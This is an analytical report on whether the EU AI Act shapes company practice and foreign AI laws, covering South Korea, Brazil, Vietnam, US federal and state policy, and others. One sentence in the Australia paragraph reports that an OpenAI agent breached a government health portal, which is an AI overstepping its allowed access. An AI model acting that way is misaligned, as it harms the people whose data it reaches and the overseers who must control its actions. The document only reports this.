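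The GDPR is Bradford's usual example of a law that companies follow worldwide, but with AI it has often led them to hold products back from Europe. Developers have also made changes only for Europeans. When ChatGPT returned to Italy in April 2023 after the country's privacy regulator had banned it, OpenAI added an age check for new Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

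However, the delays also show how much the European market is worth. Among models ranked as the world's best, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the longest to reach Europeans on the web, at 71 days, and European software developers could build on it from the start. Delays have generally become rarer, perhaps because companies learned how to comply or regulators made the rules clearer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. By then, US national security policy may have become a bigger obstacle than European regulation, since American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos.

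### What company disclosures show

Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) has the broadest data on companies that use or develop AI, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. The researchers favoured large companies and sectors where AI posed more risk to workers, and aimed to draw about 60% of the sample from developed markets. They used a language model to extract only explicit statements from the companies' public documents. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries.

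Only 13% of the companies, or about 390, said they followed a formal framework for governing AI. (The figure appears as 28.7% on one page of the report, apparently by mistake, since the text beside it puts the share without one at nearly nine in ten.) Of these, 53% cited the AI Act, or about 205 companies and 7% of the sample. The next most cited of the listed frameworks, from the US standards agency NIST, was cited by 12%.

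In a later analysis of the same data, 47% of the companies that cited the Act were based outside the EU, and 35% of those were American (Hajdari, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). That is roughly 95 companies from outside the EU, about 35 of them American. The sample includes at least 2,296 non-EU companies, so only about 4% of them cited the Act, compared with at least 16% of EU companies. Although the Act is clearly the best-known framework among companies that name one, most companies don't name any.

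A company that cites the Act may not comply with it. The researchers recorded what companies wrote and did not inspect their AI systems. A company might cite the Act because it follows the rules in Europe or is preparing for them. The main high-risk rules did not yet apply, so companies had little to comply with. Only 12.4% of the companies reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, which the Act will require for high-risk uses.

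The Act can bind a company with no physical presence in Europe if people there use its systems or their output, as National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) explains. Hajdari wrote that nearly half of the companies citing the Act had no legal obligation to follow it, but being based outside the EU does not establish that. An American software company that cites the Act may have European customers. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes this legal reach from voluntary adoption. Bradford's claim would need evidence that companies apply the rules to products or customers the Act does not cover, and the survey had no question about that.

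### Does European training data bring a developer under the Act?

Article 2 of the Act, which sets its scope, does not mention where training data comes from, so it does not support Bradford's 2023 statement that European data would bring a developer under the law. The Act's copyright rules come closer to what she described. A developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting opt-outs by authors and publishers who don't want their work used for training. According to the Act's preamble, this duty applies wherever the training took place, so a developer that sells a model in France is supposed to respect those opt-outs even if it trained the model in California. But the preamble is not binding by itself, and copyright law normally applies only within the jurisdiction that made it, so courts may read the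 duty more narrowly.

Even here, a developer's training practices matter only once it comes under the Act by selling in Europe. The European Parliament's draft, adopted the month Bradford's essay came out, had the same structure, requiring developers to follow copyright law in training before they offered a model on the market, according to *EU Legal Framework*, an overview of the rules on AI and copyright. Bradford's statement would fit the GDPR better, since that law can bind a foreign company that monitors people in Europe even if it sells nothing there.

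Her wider point about training is still somewhat persuasive. A developer cannot easily remove a publisher's work from a finished model, so if it respects the publisher's opt-out for the European market, it will probably leave that work out of the model it sells everywhere.

### General-purpose models and high-risk systems

For general-purpose models, the evidence supports a weak form of Bradford's claim. Developers that signed the Code have safety procedures that cover the models they sell worldwide, but they might have had much the same procedures without it. Enforcement could provide better evidence. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers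 from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). If either company changed a model worldwide in response, the link to EU law would be much clearer.

There is almost no evidence yet on whether companies apply the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems outside Europe, because the EU has postponed the main duties. Those duties will apply to medical devices among the last, although both 2022 forecasts predicted a worldwide effect there. Bradford's forecast seems less likely to hold for hiring tools, because a vendor that already configures its software for each customer can limit costly testing and oversight to Europe.

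## Have other governments followed the EU's AI law?

Few governments have followed the AI Act closely. Of the five countries Bradford named, only South Korea has brought a general AI law into force, and its fines are tiny compared with the EU's. Brazil's Senate has passed a bill that borrows from the AI Act. Canada's bill lapsed, and Australia and India chose to rely mainly on existing laws. In the United States, federal policy has moved away from the EU's since January 2025, although some states have passed their own AI laws.

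### The countries Bradford named

Bradford's 2023 statement was about digital rules in general, and it was well founded for privacy. Crum notes in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (2025) that the GDPR inspired privacy laws in Brazil and California. A harder test is whether the AI Act inspires other governments' AI laws in the same way.

| Country | Law or plan | Status | Main likeness to the AI Act |
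|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026 | List of sensitive uses with extra duties |
| Brazil | Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; before the lower house in spring 2026 | Risk tiers, bans and duties for high-risk uses |
| Canada | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Lapsed in January 2025 | Duties for "high-impact" systems |
| Australia | Mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI | Proposed in September 2024, dropped in December 2025 | Duties for high-risk uses |
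| India | AI Governance Guidelines | Issued in November 2025; voluntary | Very little |

Brazil's bill is the closest of these to the EU's law. It sorts AI into excessive, high and lower risk, and bans excessive-risk uses. Almada (2025), in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, describes it as inspired by the AI Act but with more emphasis on fundamental rights. Industry lobbying had already weakened some high-risk provisions by the time the bill reached the lower house, according to CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect*. Bradford argues that companies that already follow EU rules may lobby for similar laws at home. Almada points out that they can just as well lobby against such laws if they find the rules too burdensome or can limit compliance to Europe.

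Canada's bill died when the government ended the parliamentary session on 6 January 2025. Members of parliament never voted it down, but they had had two and a half years to pass it.

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, then dropped them in favour of existing laws and a new AI safety institute. It may be changing its position again. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the government was planning a crackdown after an OpenAI agent breached a government health portal.

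India's guidelines state that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at the current level of risk. Bradford has suggested that India could combine the European and American models, according to The American Bazaar, so she did not expect India to simply copy the EU's law.

### South Korea's version of the AI Act

Bradford called South Korea's law "a version of the A.I. Act", which fairly describes its outline. The law covers foreign companies whose AI affects people in South Korea, and most of its duties apply to listed "high-impact" uses. These include hiring, loan screening, medical devices, energy, transport, student assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. Companies that provide such AI must manage the risks, plan how to explain results, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparative table* (2025)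 shows that the AI Act has similar duties and adds others on data quality, automatic logging, accuracy and cybersecurity.

South Korea's law differs most from the EU's in its bans and penalties. It bans no uses of AI, and its largest fine, which applies only to certain violations, is 30 million won (about $20,000). A company that breaks the EU's high-risk rules could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the country's science ministry has also put off most investigations and fines for at least a year, except where AI causes serious harm such as deaths.

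Still, South Korea borrowed the idea from the EU but put it into effect first. Its duties for hiring and loan systems started in January 2026, while the EU's will not start until December 2027. There has been little enforcement in South Korea so far.

The Korean law also has safety duties for the largest models. The EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, although officials called Korea's a world first (Jie 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). Korea's duties cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations that also meet other criteria. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk at a tenth of that amount. The Korean threshold matches the one in President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, so this part of the law may owe more to that order than to the EU's law.

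### How the ministry softened the law

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) is the most detailed account of the Korean law. Sangchul Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry against the EU's approach in 2021 and later worked on proposals to amend the law, so he is well informed but not neutral.

Park argues that South Korea's ministry changed the purpose of the country's AI law through a decree and guidelines, without amending the law. The EU's AI Act aims to protect anyone an AI system affects, and it gives separate duties to providers, which develop systems, and deployers, which use them in their work. South Korea's law mostly protects "users", and the ministry's guidance counts many deployers as users. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system can therefore become a user whom the developer must protect, although the hospital may have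 more control than the developer over how the system affects patients.

Lawyers were still unsure in November 2026 whom South Korea's law covered. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer in Seoul, gave the example of a bank that builds its own AI to screen loan applications (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The bank could argue that the law doesn't apply because it provides loans, not AI, so it need not tell applicants about the system. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say that the reading was correct. Under the EU's AI Act, a bank that uses high-risk AI to help decide on loans will have to tell the applicants.

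Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of South Korea's parliament filed nine bills to amend the country's AI law, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Some would ease the law, for example by dropping the labelling duty where AI only corrects colours or fills in a background. But two would bring it closer to the EU's AI Act. One would classify AI that assigns tasks or manages workers as high-impact, and the AI Act already treats such systems as high-risk. The other would require developers to mark AI output in machine-readable form and companies that use their models to label it visibly, which is roughly how the AI Act divides these duties.

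The amendment parliament passed in October 2026 aimed to promote AI. It requires publicly funded projects to share their training data, according to 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*.

### Why South Korea borrowed from the EU

The EU influenced the design of South Korea's basic AI law but did not prompt the plan to legislate. South Korea had planned the law since December 2019, more than a year before the Commission proposed the AI Act. The ministry asked experts about the EU's approach soon after the Commission's proposal, and lawmakers introduced one of the first Korean AI bills on 1 July 2021, ten weeks after the proposal.

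Park attributes the EU-style design mainly to the ministry and civil society groups. The ministry, which also regulates telecoms, was competing with other ministries for control of AI, and a general law gave it more authority than separate rules for each sector would have. Civil society groups wanted strong protection of rights, including bans on some uses. South Korean technology companies supported the help for industry but worried about the regulation. An American trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI asked for clearer and lighter duties.

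This account supports only part of Bradford's theory. She says governments copy EU laws partly because the texts are ready to use, and the Korean ministry had a model at hand when it wanted to legislate quickly. But Park does not describe companies lobbying for EU rules. The de jure Brussels Effect seems to have occurred in South Korea without any contribution from the de facto one.

Korean lawmakers also borrowed a term from Canada's bill, renaming "high-risk" AI "high-impact" AI. The Canadian bill lapsed eleven days after the Korean law passed. Crum would expect governments to mix sources like this. He argues that AI is too uncertain for any one regulator to set the worldwide standard, so governments will try different rules, watch one another's results and copy selectively. He calls this experimentalist governance and expects the EU to learn from others as much as they learn from it.

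Crum's theory describes South Korea better than the idea that the country simply followed the EU, but it is hard to test because almost any partial copying fits it. The evidence would be stronger if a government changed its rules after seeing how another country's rules had worked. There was little chance for this to happen by late 2026, because the EU's high-risk rules had not taken effect and South Korea was barely enforcing its own.

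### Countries outside Bradford's list

Other countries may have followed the EU since Bradford wrote, so judging her only by her own examples could be unfair. Vietnam passed a general AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk, and its structure is closer to the EU's law than to China's model, although Vietnam is a one-party state and Bradford thought authoritarian governments were drawn to China's model. Peru brought detailed AI rules into force on the same day as South Korea. In spring 2026 Chile's Senate was considering a bill that the lower house had passed, and Privacy Laws & Business treats Chile as an example of a country copying significant parts of the AI Act.

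Chile comes closest to copying the EU's law. South Korea, Brazil and Vietnam seem to have borrowed mainly the idea of regulating AI by risk and written their own requirements. But regulators in other fields often sort activities by risk too, so risk tiers alone are weak evidence of EU influence.

China has adopted similar rules without following the EU. It has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022, deepfakes since January 2023 and public generative AI services since August 2023. Its rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU's. Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks the government is unlikely to adopt one.

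Japan and the United Kingdom have stayed further from the EU's approach. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no risk tiers, bans or fines, and the government's strongest sanction is to name companies that behave badly. The UK decided in 2023 to leave AI mostly to existing regulators, and said it would not "assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". In spring 2026, Park still counted the UK among the countries that regulate AI sector by sector, along with Singapore, Israel and Switzerland.

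The AI Act is hard to copy partly because it depends on European institutions. Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, explain that the EU has no general power to make laws about fundamental rights. It therefore based the AI Act on its power over the single market and built it like a product safety law, which relies on standards bodies and national inspectors. Most other governments can protect rights directly, so they have less reason to use this design. Almada adds that many also lack the expertise to run it. The EU itself has struggled to get standards and authorities ready on time, which supports that point.

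Almada and Radu also warned that countries that copied the law would inherit its weak protection of rights, because harms such as a loss of dignity are harder to measure than product defects. South Korea's law protects rights less well than its critics wanted, but Park blames changes that South Korea made to the EU's model.

The EU can also influence other governments through treaties. It negotiated to align the Council of Europe's convention on AI with the AI Act, and countries outside the EU can join that convention. Switzerland plans a bill to carry out the convention, so EU ideas may reach Swiss law even though Switzerland rejected a general AI law. This would not be the Brussels Effect as Bradford defines it, because other states agreed to the treaty.

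### Did the EU's delay persuade others to wait?

None of these governments seems to have officially cited the EU's delay as its reason for waiting or softening its own law. The dates make the delay an unlikely cause in most cases. Canada's bill lapsed ten months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. South Korea's ministry published its softer draft rules two months before the proposal, and India issued its guidelines two weeks before. Only Australia made its decision after the proposal, about two weeks later.

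More likely, these governments and the EU were responding to the same pressures, including fear of falling behind in AI and American opposition to regulation. Bradford had noticed the change by October 2025, when she said in her *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote* that "up until quite recently" she might have called this Europe's hour, because many countries had been adopting variations of the EU's model.

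The delay may still affect countries that have not yet passed a law. Brazilian lawmakers, for example, can now point out that the EU has not applied the kind of rules for high-risk AI that their bill would impose.

### US federal policy

Bradford suggested in June 2023 that Washington might move closer to the EU. Biden's executive order that October seemed to support her, since it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. But it was not a law passed by Congress, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

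Bradford expected growing public and political support for regulation to push Washington to act. That support limited what Trump could do and helped protect the states' power to act, but it did not produce a federal law like the EU's. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an order telling the attorney general to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 he asked Congress for a national AI law covering six areas, including child protection, intellectual property and training, but not general duties for high-risk AI. The safety commitments that developers made to the White House in September 2026 were voluntary.

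She also thought that the US might rather write rules with the EU than have the EU regulate American companies. The Biden administration discussed AI standards with the EU, but Trump instead pressed the EU to change its rules. Bradford's argument left out the option of applying such pressure, which means a government doesn't need to compromise on a joint standard.

Her third reason was the shared worry about China. She had said it could work for or against regulation, and it has mostly worked against it. In the October 2025 speech she explained that restraining American technology companies would weaken "the very weapon" the United States has in its contest with China. In early November 2026, Reuters reported Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",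 Bloomberg reported. His tone had softened since September, when he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax, but he was still far from the EU's position.

### State laws

By 2025 Bradford had narrowed her hopes for the United States to state governments, which she said could use EU rules as a template. Colorado's AI law of 2024 is the best example. It places duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Almada cites American lawyers who described the law as following the EU's, and both laws focus on high-risk uses. Colorado's law is narrower, because it deals mainly with discrimination and does not ban whole categories of AI.

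Colorado's lawmakers also had second thoughts, and in August 2025 they postponed the start of their law from 1 February to 30 June 2026. Trump's December order then criticised the law by name. An American state that borrows from the EU therefore risks conflict with the federal government, a risk California did not face when it passed its privacy law in 2018.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, shows much less sign of borrowing from the AI Act. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, is similar. Neither law has the EU's list of high-risk uses, and both use the threshold from Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations to train a model.

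The two laws resemble the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, but the EU published the Code only in July 2025. California's legislature had already passed a stricter safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, though the governor vetoed it. Both the Code and the state laws build on safety procedures that the developers had been writing for themselves since 2023, so California and New York could have arrived at much the same rules without the EU.
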